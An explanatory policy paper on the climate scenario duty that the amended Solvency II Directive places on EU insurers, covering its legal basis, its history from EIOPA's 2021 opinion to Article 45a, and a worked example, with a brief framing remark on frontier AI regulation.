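# Climate Scenario Analysis in the Amended Solvency II Directive, and What It Suggests for Frontier AI Rules

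## How EU insurers assess their own risks, and which rules bind them

In climate scenario analysis, a company works out what would happen to its business under a described path of warming or emissions cuts. From 30 January 2027, EU law will require insurers with a material exposure to climate risk to do this over horizons of decades, with an exemption for small and simple firms. The requirement comes from *Directive (EU) 2025/2 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the "amending Directive", which changes Solvency II, the EU's prudential law for insurers. The amending Directive also requires insurers to keep plans with quantifiable targets for the financial risks arising from sustainability factors. Until 2027, long-term scenario analysis remains a supervisory expectation, which the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) set out in a non-binding opinion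 to national supervisors in 2021. People who write rules for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, face a similar choice about when to turn guidance on risk assessment into law, and can examine the insurance case as one precedent.

### Solvency II and the one-year capital requirement

An insurer collects premiums now and promises payments later, sometimes decades later, so its customers depend on it having the money when they claim. Solvency II, formally the European Union's *Directive 2009/138/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009), exists mainly to protect those customers. According to its recitals (the numbered paragraphs in which EU legislators give their reasons), the main objective of insurance supervision is to protect policyholders and beneficiaries. Financial stability and fair markets are also objectives, but they must not undermine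 the main one. Solvency II has applied since 2016 to insurers and to reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, but very small firms are exempt.

Solvency II's central number is the Solvency Capital Requirement. Article 101 of Directive 2009/138/EC defines this as the value-at-risk of an insurer's basic own funds (roughly, its assets minus its liabilities) at a confidence level of 99.5% over one year. The requirement is therefore the smallest amount that the fall in those funds over the next 12 months has at most a 0.5% chance of exceeding. If an insurer's requirement is €100 million, its estimated chance of losing more than that in the coming year is about one in 200, and holding €100 million should allow it to survive the other 199 cases.

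Most insurers use a standard formula, which calculates the capital needed for each category of risk separately and then combines the results. Others use their own internal model, which the supervisor must first approve. Either way, the insurer recalculates its capital requirement at least once a year. Article 101 requires the calculation to cover all quantifiable risks, including at least non-life, life and health underwriting risk, market risk, credit risk and operational risk. Operational risk includes legal risk but excludes reputational risk and risks arising from strategic decisions. The insurer counts future business only if it expects to write it in the next 12 months.

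Supervisors intervene more firmly as an insurer's capital falls further below the Solvency Capital Requirement towards a lower threshold, the Minimum Capital Requirement. An insurer that falls below this minimum and cannot recover within a short period loses its licence.

### The Own Risk and Solvency Assessment

Recital 29 of the European Union's Solvency II Directive states that some risks "may only be properly addressed through governance requirements", meaning rules on how a company runs itself, rather than through a capital figure. One of these requirements is the Own Risk and Solvency Assessment (ORSA), which every insurer must carry out. The insurer's board (or equivalent body) is ultimately responsible for compliance.

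Article 45 sets the minimum contents of the assessment. The insurer estimates its overall solvency needs in light of its risk profile, its business strategy and the risk limits it has approved. It checks that it meets the capital requirements continuously and has set aside enough for the claims it already owes or expects. It also examines how far its own risks depart from the assumptions behind the Solvency Capital Requirement. The standard formula describes a fairly typical insurer, so its assumptions may not fit a company that mostly sells flood cover along one stretch of coast.

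The important provision for climate risk is Article 45(2), which requires an insurer to have processes to identify and assess the risks it faces "in the short and long term", including those to which it "could be exposed". That wording dates from 2009 and has no one-year limit.

The amending Directive will also require insurers to consider the macroeconomic situation and possible developments in financial markets. Examples in the text include climate change and pandemics. Insurers will have to assess whether they could pay what they owe on time under stressed conditions. If a supervisor makes a reasoned request, they must also consider risks to the wider financial system, including those their own activities might create. Small and non-complex insurers are exempt from this last requirement.

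The 2009 text required insurers to repeat the assessment "regularly" and without delay after any significant change in their risk profile. From 2027 they must normally repeat it every year. Small and non-complex insurers and certain captives (insurers that cover only the risks of the industrial or commercial group they belong to) may do so every two years, unless the supervisor decides that a particular firm needs to do it more often. All insurers must still reassess after a significant change.

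An ORSA is written for the insurer itself and for its national supervisor. Article 45 makes the assessment an integral part of business strategy and requires the insurer to take it into account in strategic decisions. The supervisor receives the results of every assessment. The public gets a different document, the annual solvency and financial condition report.

Article 45(7) expressly rules out using the ORSA to set a capital requirement. An insurer might conclude that severe warming by 2050 would ruin it, but it would not have to hold more capital as a result. A supervisor who reads that conclusion can press the insurer to improve its governance. The supervisor can also impose a capital add-on, which raises one firm's Solvency Capital Requirement, but only in cases the Directive lists, such as when the standard formula fails to capture the firm's risk profile. Recital 27 calls the add-on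 a last resort. Most of the ORSA's effect therefore has to come from boards changing their plans and supervisors asking difficult questions.

### Why climate risk fits a one-year measure badly

Climate change can cost an insurer money through physical risk and transition risk. EIOPA's *Opinion on the supervision of the use of climate change risk scenarios* (2021) takes its definitions of both from the European Commission. Physical risk comes from the effects of a changing climate, which can be acute events such as storms, floods and heatwaves, or chronic changes such as rising seas. Transition risk comes from the move to a low-carbon economy, for instance when a carbon tax, a new technology, a lawsuit or a shift in customers' tastes lowers the value of an investment. A company that insures houses on a flood plain faces mainly physical risk, while a life insurer with a large holding of oil-company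 bonds faces mainly transition risk.

Recital 31 of the amending Directive gives two reasons why the Solvency Capital Requirement handles such risks poorly. The first is that they are difficult to quantify. A 99.5% value-at-risk needs a probability distribution of losses, and past claims are a weak basis for estimating one in a climate insurers have not yet experienced. The second is that many of the losses occur after the requirement's 12-month horizon. The example climate horizons in EIOPA's opinion are much longer: five to ten years for the short term, about 30 for the medium term and about 80 for the long term.

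There is arguably a third reason, which recital 31 does not mention. EIOPA counts reputational and strategic risk among the forms climate risk can take, but these are the two risks that Article 101 excludes from operational risk, and a longer time horizon alone would not change that.

A one-year measure still captures some climate risk. EIOPA cites strong evidence that climate change already affects the frequency and severity of extreme weather, and some of that effect will show up in this year's claims. Transition risk can also be sudden, because investors who change their minds about future climate policy can mark down carbon-intensive assets in an afternoon. The measure misses slower risks, such as flooding in a district that is dry today but will flood once the sea has risen.

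Insurers can use scenario analysis to study that slower part without first agreeing on probabilities. The insurer assumes a path of warming and policy, then works out what it would do to claims, investments and the business plan. The result is conditional on that path. If an insurer finds that it would lose 30% of its own funds if warming reached three degrees, it cannot turn that finding into a one-in-200 capital charge without a probability for the scenario. This makes the ORSA a natural place for the exercise, and the new Article 45a puts it there.

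### Which texts bind, and whom

EU insurance supervision runs on a stack of texts with very different legal force. From strongest to weakest:

| Kind of text | Who makes it | Whom it addresses | What follows if the addressee ignores it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Directive | European Parliament and Council | Member states, which write it into national law | The Commission can take the state to court; supervisors enforce the national law against insurers |
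| Delegated acts and technical standards | The Commission; EIOPA drafts the technical standards | Insurers and supervisors directly, when in the form of a regulation | Supervisors enforce them as law |
| Guidelines | EIOPA | National supervisors or insurers | A supervisor must give reasons, and EIOPA publishes the refusal |
| Opinions and guidance | EIOPA | Mainly national supervisors; guidance also helps insurers | No direct legal consequence |

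Solvency II is a directive, so it binds insurers through national statutes. The law firm DLA Piper lists several, including Belgium's Act of 13 March 2016 and Denmark's Insurance Business Act. Member states have until 29 January 2027 to change their statutes to implement the amending Directive.

Under the consolidated text of its founding regulation (European Union, 2025), EIOPA may investigate a national supervisor that appears to be in breach of the law and recommend a remedy. If the supervisor has not complied a month later, the Commission may issue a formal opinion requiring it to act. As a final step, EIOPA can bypass the supervisor and give orders to an insurer, but only where the rule in question applies directly to insurers. The ORSA article is part of a directive and takes effect through national law, so EIOPA appears unable to use this final step to enforce it.

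**Delegated acts and technical standards** fill in detail that a directive leaves open. The Commission adopts delegated acts under powers that Parliament and the Council have given it. A delegated act that is a regulation applies without any national statute. DLA Piper's Danish example is Delegated Regulation 2021/1256, which required insurers to build sustainability risks into their governance and risk management. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) .../... amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2015/35* (2025) revises the main delegated regulation under Solvency II on subjects including equity risk and proportionality.

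Technical standards go through more steps. They must be technical and may not contain policy choices. EIOPA writes a draft, normally after a public consultation and an analysis of costs and benefits, and the Commission then has three months to decide whether to adopt it. If the Commission wants changes, it returns the draft, and EIOPA has six weeks to respond. Parliament or the Council can block regulatory technical standards, the kind that supplement a directive, by objecting within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. If EIOPA misses its deadline for a draft, the Commission can set a new one, and it may proceed without EIOPA's draft only if EIOPA misses the new deadline too.

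Under Article 16 of EIOPA's founding regulation, supervisors and insurers "shall make every effort to comply" with its guidelines, but a supervisor may decline if it states its reasons. Each supervisor has two months to declare whether it will comply. If one declines, EIOPA publishes that fact and sometimes the reasons. EIOPA has issued guidelines on the ORSA that build on Article 45 of the Solvency II Directive.

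The European Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, settled the legal status of such guidelines in a banking case, *Fédération bancaire française (FBF) v Autorité de contrôle prudentiel et de résolution* (2021). The European Banking Authority (EBA), EIOPA's counterpart for banks, had issued guidelines on how banks should design and sell retail products. In September 2017 the French supervisor announced that it complied with them. The French banking federation asked France's Council of State to annul that announcement, arguing that the EBA had no power to issue the guidelines, and the Council of State referred the matter to the Court of Justice.

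The European Court of Justice held that the guidelines are not binding. Supervisors may depart from them if they give reasons, and the legislature had given the EBA only "a power to exhort and to persuade", so nobody can bring a direct action to annul them. But the guidelines may lead supervisors to push banks to change their practices significantly, and national courts must take them into consideration when deciding disputes. The Court was therefore willing to review their validity strictly when a national court asks. It then upheld them, against the advice of its Advocate General, Michal Bobek. The EBA (2021) welcomed the judgment the same day and stressed the duty to make every effort to comply. Since the EBA's regulation and EIOPA's share the wording on which the Court relied, the reasoning should also apply to insurance.

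**Opinions and guidance.** EIOPA's opinions to supervisors have a weaker legal basis. Article 29(1)(a) of its founding regulation merely lists "providing opinions to competent authorities" among the ways to build a common supervisory culture, and supervisors do not have to declare whether they will follow an opinion. EIOPA's published answers to questions are also non-binding, as is the application guidance it issued in 2022, which uses worked examples to help insurers with climate scenarios.

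Such texts can still matter to an insurer, because the supervisor who reads its ORSA may have adopted them. DLA Piper reports that the Austrian supervisor told insurers in its 2022 ORSA guidelines to consider EIOPA's application guidance. Belgium's central bank, which supervises insurers there, expects them to cover physical and transition risks in the ORSA over the short and long term. EIOPA also presented its 2021 opinion as a reading of Articles 41, 44 and 45 of Solvency II, which are binding law. An insurer breaks no rule merely by disregarding the opinion, but its supervisor may well conclude that it has failed in its legal duty under Article 45 to assess its long-term risks.

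## From supervisory opinion to directive, 2021 to 2027

Five years and nine months separate EIOPA's opinion on climate scenarios from the day the exercise becomes a legal duty. The main steps are:

| Date | Step | Legal force |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 April 2021 | EIOPA publishes its opinion | Non-binding, addressed to national supervisors |
| 6 July 2021 | The Commission promises to require climate scenario analysis by law | Political commitment |
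| 22 September 2021 | The Commission proposes the amending Directive, including Article 45a | None until Parliament and Council adopt it |
| 2 August 2022 | EIOPA publishes its application guidance | Non-binding |
| August 2022 | Delegated Regulation 2021/1256 begins to apply | Binds insurers directly, but only on sustainability risks in general |
| 27 November 2024 | Parliament and Council sign the amending Directive | None until it enters into force |
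| 8 January 2025 | The amending Directive appears in the Official Journal | Binds member states from 28 January 2025 |
| 30 January 2027 | The new rules apply | Bind insurers through national law |

EIOPA published the opinion first and the guidance second, and the legislators adopted the law last. But the Commission had proposed the law more than ten months before EIOPA published the guidance, and it was already preparing legislation on climate risk when the opinion came out.

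### Where the two-scenario test came from

The core of the legal duty in Article 45a, testing a business against one lower-warming and one higher-warming scenario, began as advice on what companies should disclose. In June 2017 the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures, which the G20's Financial Stability Board had set up, recommended that companies publish climate-related information. The Commission incorporated those recommendations into non-binding reporting guidelines in 2019. Under the guidelines, large companies describe how their business would hold up in at least one scenario of 2°C or lower and one above 2°C. EIOPA cited the guidelines when it asked for a similar pair in 2021, and a version of that pair is now in Article 45a.

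In September 2019, at the Commission's request, EIOPA recommended that insurers deal with climate risks beyond the one-year horizon through their governance, risk management and ORSA. It added that the scenarios would need a consistent set of quantitative parameters, which still required work. It then asked supervisors across the European Economic Area what insurers were doing, and found that at most 13% of the ORSAs they examined referred to climate scenarios. EIOPA's *Draft Opinion on the supervision of the use of climate change risk* (2020) went out for consultation that October, with the survey results and a cost-benefit analysis attached.

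### What EIOPA expected of insurers

The opinion sets out what supervisors should expect of insurers. EIOPA based it on Solvency II, two articles of the main delegated regulation, and its own ORSA guidelines.

An insurer should first identify which climate risks are material to it. A risk is material if ignoring it could influence the decisions or judgement of the board and relevant staff who use the assessment. EIOPA wanted insurers to combine qualitative analysis with numbers, such as the carbon footprint of their investments or the location of the property they cover. An insurer that finds nothing material has to explain how it reached that conclusion. EIOPA also warned insurers not to dismiss physical risk too early just because reinsurance currently covers it.

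Where appropriate, the insurer should then test its material risks against at least two long-term scenarios. In one, warming stays below 2°C, and preferably at or below 1.5°C. In the other, it exceeds 2°C. The tests are meant to show whether the business strategy would survive under different conditions, and the insurer can use one scenario as a reference for the other. EIOPA allowed an insurer to choose another combination of temperatures if that suited its exposures better.

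EIOPA expected long-term analysis to be less precise and less frequent than the rest of the ORSA, and it let insurers with no experience start with a largely qualitative exercise. Supervisors should still expect the scope and sophistication of the work to improve systematically. Insurers should include the results in the ORSA report to the supervisor, along with their methods, main assumptions and conclusions. EIOPA said that two years after publication it would start monitoring how supervisors applied the opinion.

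EIOPA said in 2021 that the opinion was "only confirming and clarifying existing EU legislation", and its *Public statement on the monitoring exercise* (2025) repeats that the aim was not to introduce new rules. This is only partly convincing. Article 45 of Solvency II does oblige insurers to assess long-term risks, but it does not mention two scenarios, a temperature or a horizon of decades. An insurer that assessed its climate risk in another sensible way could have complied fully with Article 45 and still fallen short of the opinion.

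### Why the Commission wanted a law as well

The Commission already favoured stronger rules on climate risk before EIOPA published its opinion, so it cannot have legislated because insurers had ignored that opinion. According to the Regulatory Scrutiny Board's *Review of the Solvency II Directive* (2021), the Commission submitted its draft impact assessment to the Board, which checks the quality of such documents, on 19 March 2021. The draft's preferred options included stronger requirements on climate and sustainability risks under "Pillar 2", the part of Solvency II that deals with governance and supervision. EIOPA published its opinion a month later. Commission officials could, however, read EIOPA's consultation draft and its survey, which showed how few insurers used scenarios.

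The Commission's stated reason was that the existing law was unclear. Solvency II required insurers to manage all their risks and named several categories, but not climate or environmental risks. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2021) concludes that this could leave insurers unsure whether and where to reflect such risks, and that they might therefore manage them poorly. The draft impact assessment also argues that common rules would stop national supervisors from developing different practices, which matters most to groups that own insurers in several member states.

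EIOPA read the provisions as already requiring climate risk assessment, while the Commission thought the same provisions left insurers in doubt. Both can be right, because a general duty may cover a risk without making that obvious to those who must comply.

The Commission had also made a political commitment in its European Green Deal communication of December 2019, promising to integrate climate and environmental risks better into prudential rules. On 6 July 2021, eleven weeks after the opinion, it committed itself to amending Solvency II to require insurers to carry out climate scenario analysis. The trade publication InsuranceERM obtained a draft of the proposal, and its *European Commission to mandate climate scenario analysis in Solvency II* (2021) reported on the draft the day before the proposal's release. It noted that larger insurers had already had to run climate scenarios and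 stress tests, and that the directive's new article would extend the practice to most of the industry.

### What the Commission thought it would cost

The draft impact assessment put the recurring cost of the climate and sustainability requirements at less than €200,000 a year for each insurer. It also mentioned, without figures, the one-off cost to insurers and supervisors of building expertise, and higher premiums where insurers pass costs on to customers.

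The €200,000 figure probably does not come from a costing of Article 45a, because the draft's source for it is a Commission staff document from 2018, three years before the article was written. EIOPA was confident that the benefits of its opinion would most likely outweigh the costs, but it acknowledged that it had not directly estimated the cost of developing the tools and that doing so would be hard.

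EIOPA's survey covered 1,682 insurers, about three quarters of those under Solvency II, which implies a total of around 2,200. If all 2,200 spent the full €200,000, the total cost would be about €450 million a year. The real figure should be lower, since €200,000 is an upper limit and the proposal exempted some insurers from scenario analysis. The same draft estimated that taking 186 small insurers out of Solvency II altogether could save up to €500 million in ongoing compliance costs, or about €2.7 million each. If both estimates are even roughly right, the climate requirements are a small part of what Solvency II costs a typical firm.

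The draft does not quantify the benefits of these requirements. It lists a better understanding of climate risk among insurers, more consistent supervision, greater resilience, and an indirect incentive to invest sustainably. The lack of numbers is understandable, because the main benefit would be losses that insurers avoid decades from now, but it means the Commission never showed in figures that the benefits exceed the costs.

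According to the European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021), the whole package would release up to €90 billion of insurers' capital in the short term. Depending on market conditions, it would also raise their own funds in excess of requirements by up to €30 billion. Those amounts come from changes to capital and valuation rules, so they are not evidence of whether scenario analysis is worthwhile. The Commission considered lowering capital requirements for green investments, a more direct way of using capital rules for climate policy, but preferred to strengthen risk management.

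### August 2022: guidance and a binding regulation

EIOPA started consulting on its application guidance on 10 December 2021 (EIOPA, *Feedback Statement*, 2022), more than two months after the Commission's proposal became public. It published the final version on 2 August 2022, after a pilot exercise with interested parties (EIOPA, 2022). EIOPA wanted the guidance to lower the cost of following the opinion, particularly for small and mid-sized insurers, and to make the information that supervisors receive easier to compare.

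The guidance contains case studies of mock life and non-life insurers. Lowet (2022), a consultant and lobbyist on EU affairs, described them later that month in *Preserving the full meaning of the O in the ORSA*. The "O" stands for "own", and the title points to a difficulty with official examples. The more detailed they are, the more likely insurers are to copy them instead of thinking about their own business. EIOPA had acknowledged this tension in its opinion, saying it wanted some standardisation but also an assessment that reflected each insurer's own risk.

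Delegated Regulation 2021/1256 began to apply in the same month. Work on it had also started before the opinion, and the Commission published a draft in June 2020. In the accompanying explanation, the Commission traced the initiative to its action plan on sustainable finance, in which it had announced that it would clarify how financial firms should integrate sustainability into their duties towards clients. From August 2022, EU law therefore required insurers to consider sustainability risks in both risk management and the ORSA, but only opinion and guidance covered the method of long-term scenario analysis.

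### How the text changed

The scenario duty was a minor part of a large reform. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)581* (2021) sets out five objectives for the review, none of which mentions climate risk by name, and the European Parliament's *Amendments to the Solvency II Directive* (2021), a summary of the proposal, covers the duty in two sentences. The Council agreed its negotiating position in June 2022 and reached a provisional deal with Parliament in December 2023. Parliament approved the text in April 2024 and the Council in November. Climate scenarios probably had little effect on how long this took, given how much capital was at stake in other parts of the reform.

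The wording still moved, both between the opinion and the proposal and during the negotiations:

| | EIOPA's opinion (April 2021) | Commission's proposal (September 2021) | Final Article 45a |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooler scenario | Below 2°C, preferably no more than 1.5°C | Below 2°C | Below 2°C |
| Warmer scenario | Above 2°C | 2°C or higher | Significantly higher than 2°C |
| Time horizon | Decades may be appropriate; examples run to about 80 years | "Long-term", with no number | "Long-term", with no number |
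| Frequency of analysis | Less than annual if the insurer can justify it; no maximum interval | In proportion to the risk, at least every three years | Same as the proposal |
| Review of the scenarios | As exposures, methods and data change | At least every three years | At least every three years, drawing on how earlier tools performed |
| Who need not run scenarios | Insurers that explain why climate risk is not material | Insurers without material exposure, and "low-risk profile" insurers | Insurers without material exposure, and small and non-complex insurers |

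EIOPA linked its preference for a 1.5°C scenario to the EU's climate commitments. The European Commission (2021) left 1.5°C out of its proposal and did not explain why in the recital on scenario analysis. An insurer can therefore satisfy the law with a lower-warming scenario of, say, 1.8°C. This matters mainly for transition risk, because holding warming to 1.5°C generally takes faster emissions cuts, which hurt carbon-intensive investments more.

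The final law set a stricter requirement for the warmer scenario. Under the Commission's wording, an insurer could have compared 1.9°C with 2.0°C and learned almost nothing. The word "significantly" rules out that comparison, but it leaves insurers to guess how much warmer the scenario must be. Recital 31 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2025/2* (2025) gives no reason for the word.

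The environmental law charity ClientEarth (2022) suggested that the Directive could require scenarios of 30 years or more, long enough to cover the EU's path to its 2050 net-zero target. It pointed out that the UK's insurance supervisor already referred to a horizon on the order of decades. The legislators set no minimum horizon in Article 45a. They added a sentence to Article 44 that requires insurers to consider the short, medium and long term when they assess sustainability risks, but did not define those terms in years.

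**Frequency.** EIOPA argued for updating the analysis less than once a year because scenarios spanning decades are not very sensitive to short-term developments. That argument sets no maximum interval, so an insurer whose exposures never changed might have relied on the same analysis for many years. The Commission accepted the principle but capped the interval at three years. Parliament and Council later added a requirement to consider how well earlier tools had worked, which fits EIOPA's view that methods in this young field would have to evolve.

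The directive departs furthest from the opinion on exemptions. EIOPA did not exempt any insurer on grounds of size. It recognised that risk management costs weigh more heavily on small insurers, but argued that a firm active in only a few local markets may also find the analysis simpler. The Commission had found in its evaluation of Solvency II that insurers, especially smaller ones, were spending significant sums on compliance, and its proposal tried to reduce that burden across the whole framework. The proposal therefore exempted "low-risk profile" insurers from running scenarios but still required them to assess whether their climate risk is material. Parliament and Council kept this arrangement but renamed the category "small and non-complex".

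The law is stricter than the opinion on frequency and the gap between the scenarios, and it does not let insurers replace the two temperatures with another pair, as the opinion did. It is looser on the 1.5°C goal, the time horizon and small firms.

Parliament and Council also added sustainability disclosure, which the Commission had left out of its proposal to avoid duplicating its separate plans for corporate reporting. The final text requires insurers to state publicly whether they have a material exposure to climate change risks.

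The amended directive also requires insurers to keep sustainability risk plans. Paul Tang, a member of the European Parliament, had proposed a more ambitious duty. In *60 Amendments of Paul TANG related to 2021/0295(COD)*, he argued that some fossil-intensive assets are bound to lose their value if the EU keeps to its climate law, and that insurers should therefore adopt transition plans that include divesting from environmentally harmful activities. The legislators settled on plans with quantifiable targets for managing financial risk, and Article 44 does not mention divestment.

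### From publication to application

When the Commission published its proposal, the consultancy Deloitte expected the amendments to enter into force in 2023 or 2024 and to apply in member states about 18 months later (*The EU's Solvency II proposal*). They entered into force in January 2025 instead, and member states got two years before the amendments applied.

The opinion came 69 months before the application date. The Commission made its proposal after about five months, negotiation and adoption took another 38, and the remaining 26 are mostly for member states and insurers to prepare. EIOPA wrote its guidance during the negotiations, so the guidance added no time. Issuing non-binding rules first does not seem to have delayed the binding ones in this case, and it gave supervisors something to use during a wait that would have been long anyway.

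Article 45a will apply to insurers only once national parliaments and governments, such as those of Belgium and Denmark, have amended their insurance statutes. At the start of December 2026, they had less than two months until the 29 January 2027 deadline. If a country misses it, its insurers would for the time being remain subject to the general terms of Delegated Regulation 2021/1256 and whatever their supervisor has adopted from EIOPA's opinion.

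## What Article 45a requires

Article 45a has five paragraphs and fewer than 300 words in English. An insurer must assess whether its exposure to climate risk is material. If it is, the insurer must specify at least two long-term scenarios, analyse how each would affect its business, and repeat the analysis at least every three years. Under the last paragraph, small and non-complex insurers only have to assess materiality, and larger insurers cannot apply for the same exemption.

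### The materiality assessment

Under paragraph 1, every insurer must assess whether it has "any material exposure to climate change risks" and "demonstrate the materiality" of that exposure in its ORSA. An insurer that finds no material exposure presumably needs to give evidence too, although the literal wording doesn't require it. In recital 31, the European Parliament and Council ask all insurers for the assessment, and stating a conclusion without evidence would probably not count as one.

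Many insurers would have fallen short of this a few years ago. According to the survey annexed to EIOPA's 2021 opinion, insurers often mentioned climate change in a section on emerging risks, but only in generic terms, without assessing how it would affect their own business.

The Directive does not define "material". As the asset manager Amundi notes, it sets no threshold, so insurers have to choose and justify their own. This is probably the most important choice an insurer makes under Article 45a. An insurer that sets its threshold at 20% of own funds may never have to run a scenario, while a similar firm that chooses 2% has to run two. EIOPA defines a risk as material if ignoring it could influence the board's decisions, but this helps only a little, because the board has considerable control over what influences it.

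Amundi also describes the exposure assessment as due every three years, but the legal text is stricter. Its three-year limits apply to the scenarios, whereas paragraph 1 ties the exposure assessment to the ordinary identification of risks in the ORSA, which most insurers must perform annually.

### Choosing the scenarios

Paragraph 2 requires one scenario in which the global temperature increase "remains below two degrees Celsius" and one in which it is "significantly higher". The insurer chooses everything else, and can build its own scenarios or adapt public ones, such as those of the Network for Greening the Financial System, a group of central banks and supervisors that released its first set in June 2020.

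The paragraph does not specify the baseline for the two degrees or the year in which warming is to be measured. The baseline is presumably pre-industrial, as in the Paris Agreement. The word "remains" seems to exclude a scenario in which warming exceeds two degrees and later falls back below it.

Scenarios with the same temperature can also differ in how abruptly the economy changes. Governments could keep warming to 1.8°C by raising carbon prices gradually from today, or by doing little until 2035 and then raising them very fast. The second path would do more damage to an insurer's investments. EIOPA expected the two scenarios to span a sufficiently wide range of physical and transition risks. Article 45a contains no such condition, so an insurer could pick the gentlest path available below two degrees.

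Article 45a does not define **"long-term"** in years. EIOPA suggested that decades may be appropriate, but few insurers in its survey had looked that far ahead. One had tested its investments against warming of 1.5°C, 2°C and 3°C over the 15 years from 2018 to 2033, and most other analyses covered one to five years or gave no period. Five years can hardly count as long-term under Article 45a, though 15 might. Insurers have a practical reason to prefer short horizons, since their business plans typically run for three to five years. Some respondents to EIOPA's consultation on its application guidance warned that results for distant decades would be of little use in managing the company. EIOPA replied that climate change operates on a much longer timescale and that the ORSA might need a new approach to deal with it.

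**"Significantly higher"** is just as open to interpretation. A scenario of 2.1°C surely fails and one of 3°C probably passes, but 2.5°C could go either way. In its statement on the monitoring exercise, EIOPA (2025) says its opinion called for a scenario in which temperatures "significantly exceed 2°C", but the opinion says only "exceeds 2°C". EIOPA's wording is now closer to the directive's, but it still doesn't specify a number.

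Some insurers have already used demanding scenarios. One of Europe's largest insurance groups used temperature paths of up to 4°C, according to EIOPA's survey. Another insurer used a high-emissions pathway from the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel. The scenario raised flood losses by 38% and coastal submersion losses by 82%. It also raised the loss ratio, meaning claims as a share of premiums, by 50% in certain property segments.

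### Analysing the impact and reviewing the scenarios

Paragraph 3 requires the ORSA to contain, at regular intervals, an analysis of the scenarios' impact "on the business of the undertaking". The intervals must be proportionate to the insurer's climate risks and no longer than three years. An insurer expanding quickly along a low-lying coast may therefore need to repeat the analysis sooner.

The paragraph does not require a solvency ratio or any other particular figure. When EIOPA surveyed supervisors, 58% of the climate analyses they had found in ORSAs were purely qualitative, 20% were quantitative and 22% were both. A qualitative account might satisfy the wording of paragraph 3, but a supervisor could reasonably find it thin from a large insurer that has had EIOPA's opinion since 2021.

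Under paragraph 4, the insurer must also review the scenarios at least every three years, update them where necessary, and take into account "the performance of tools and principles" it used before. An insurer can check the tools and data behind a long-term scenario within a few years. For example, it can compare a flood model's expected claims with the claims it paid, or find out whether its data on the location of insured buildings were good enough to use. Nobody can tell in 2030 whether a scenario for 2055 was right, and a scenario is not meant as a forecast.

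### A worked example

A hypothetical property insurer has annual premiums of €400 million, well above the limit for small and non-complex firms. It has own funds of €360 million and a Solvency Capital Requirement of €200 million, calculated with the standard formula, so its solvency ratio (own funds divided by the requirement) is 180%. Its financial year ends on 31 December, and its board approves the ORSA each year on 30 November.

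The board decides that a climate risk is material if it could cost 5% of own funds, which is €18 million. A severe river flood would cost the insurer €15 million after reinsurance on today's flood maps, but €40 million on projected maps for the 2050s, so the insurer's physical risk is material. The insurer also holds €100 million of shares and bonds in carbon-intensive companies, and an 18% fall in their value would reach the threshold.

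The insurer then specifies two scenarios that run to 2055. In one, governments raise carbon prices abruptly in the early 2030s and warming never exceeds 1.7°C. In the other, climate policy stalls and the world is on course for 3.2°C by 2100. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that all the modelled losses hit today's balance sheet at once:

| | Today | 1.7°C scenario | 3.2°C scenario |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
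| Loss on investments | – | €50 million | €16 million |
| Extra claims, after reinsurance and premium increases | – | €10 million | €110 million |
| Own funds | €360 million | €300 million | €234 million |
| Solvency Capital Requirement | €200 million | €200 million | €260 million |
| Solvency ratio | 180% | 150% | 90% |

In the 3.2°C scenario, the ratio falls below 100% partly because losses reduce own funds and partly because worse floods increase the possible losses in any one year, which raises the requirement.

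These results depend heavily on what the insurer assumes about its own behaviour. Property policies usually last a year, so it could raise premiums or leave the riskiest districts long before 2055. If it assumed that it would always do so in time, the ratio might barely move, but the company would have far fewer customers. The analysis should include that loss of customers, which is also an impact on the business.

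If the board stops selling new policies in the lowest-lying districts, extra claims in the 3.2°C scenario drop to €80 million and the requirement drops to €220 million, so own funds are €264 million and the ratio is 120%. Article 45a does not oblige the board to make this change, although Article 45 requires it to take the ORSA into account in strategic decisions.

The insurer's calendar would look like this:

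| Date | What the insurer does |
| --- | --- |
| 30 January 2027 | The new rules begin to apply |
| 30 November 2027 | Completes an ORSA with the materiality assessment, both scenarios and the first impact analysis |
| By 5 May 2028 | Publishes its first statement on material climate exposure, in its report on 2027 |
| November 2028 and 2029 | Repeats the ORSA and materiality assessment; need not repeat the scenario analysis |
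| By 30 November 2030 | Reviews the scenarios and completes the second impact analysis |
| November 2031 and 2032 | Repeats the ORSA and materiality assessment |
| By 30 November 2033 | Reviews the scenarios again and completes the third impact analysis |

After 2028, the public statement appears every spring. This calendar is based on the assumptions that the new disclosure rules first cover the 2027 financial year and that the first impact analysis belongs in the 2027 ORSA, although Article 45a sets no date for that analysis. An insurer might argue that it has until January 2030, three years after the rules begin to apply, to complete it. That reading seems risky, because paragraph 2 requires a firm with material exposure to specify its scenarios and allows no grace period.

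At the 2030 review, the insurer might find that its flood model predicted claims of €12 million a year for 2028 and 2029, while actual claims averaged €18 million. Two years of claims are weak evidence that the model is wrong, since one wet winter could explain the gap. The insurer should still investigate whether the gap came from the model or the weather, and adjust the model if necessary before using it again.

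If the insurer bought a large portfolio of coastal home policies in 2029, its risk profile would change significantly and Article 45 would require a new ORSA without delay. A new scenario analysis would not automatically be due, but the 2027 analysis would describe the insurer as it was before the purchase, so waiting until November 2030 to update it would be hard to defend.

### What the insurer must publish

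The insurer sends its ORSA to the supervisor and does not have to publish it. Under Article 51(1b)(e), however, it must indicate in its solvency and financial condition report whether it has a material exposure to climate change risks and, where relevant, whether it has "put in place any actions". It must publish that report within 18 weeks of the end of its financial year.

The statement goes in the part of the report for market professionals. The part for policyholders contains only a brief description of the insurer's risk profile, including sustainability risks. The insurer in the example could write that it has a material exposure and has stopped selling policies in certain districts. It would not have to publish its scenarios, its 5% threshold or the ratio of 90%. A reader who compares two insurers may therefore see that only one reports a material exposure, but not be able to tell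 whether their risks differ or only their thresholds.

Under Solvency II, a supervisor can normally let an insurer withhold information from this report if publication would give competitors a significant undue advantage, or if the insurer owes a customer or business partner confidentiality. Article 53(4) removes that option for the climate statement and for the information on capital and risk profile, including the amount of the Solvency Capital Requirement. A supervisor therefore cannot excuse an insurer from disclosing whether its climate exposure is material. This should do insurers little harm, since a competitor could gain little from such a short statement.

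### Climate change as a macroeconomic risk

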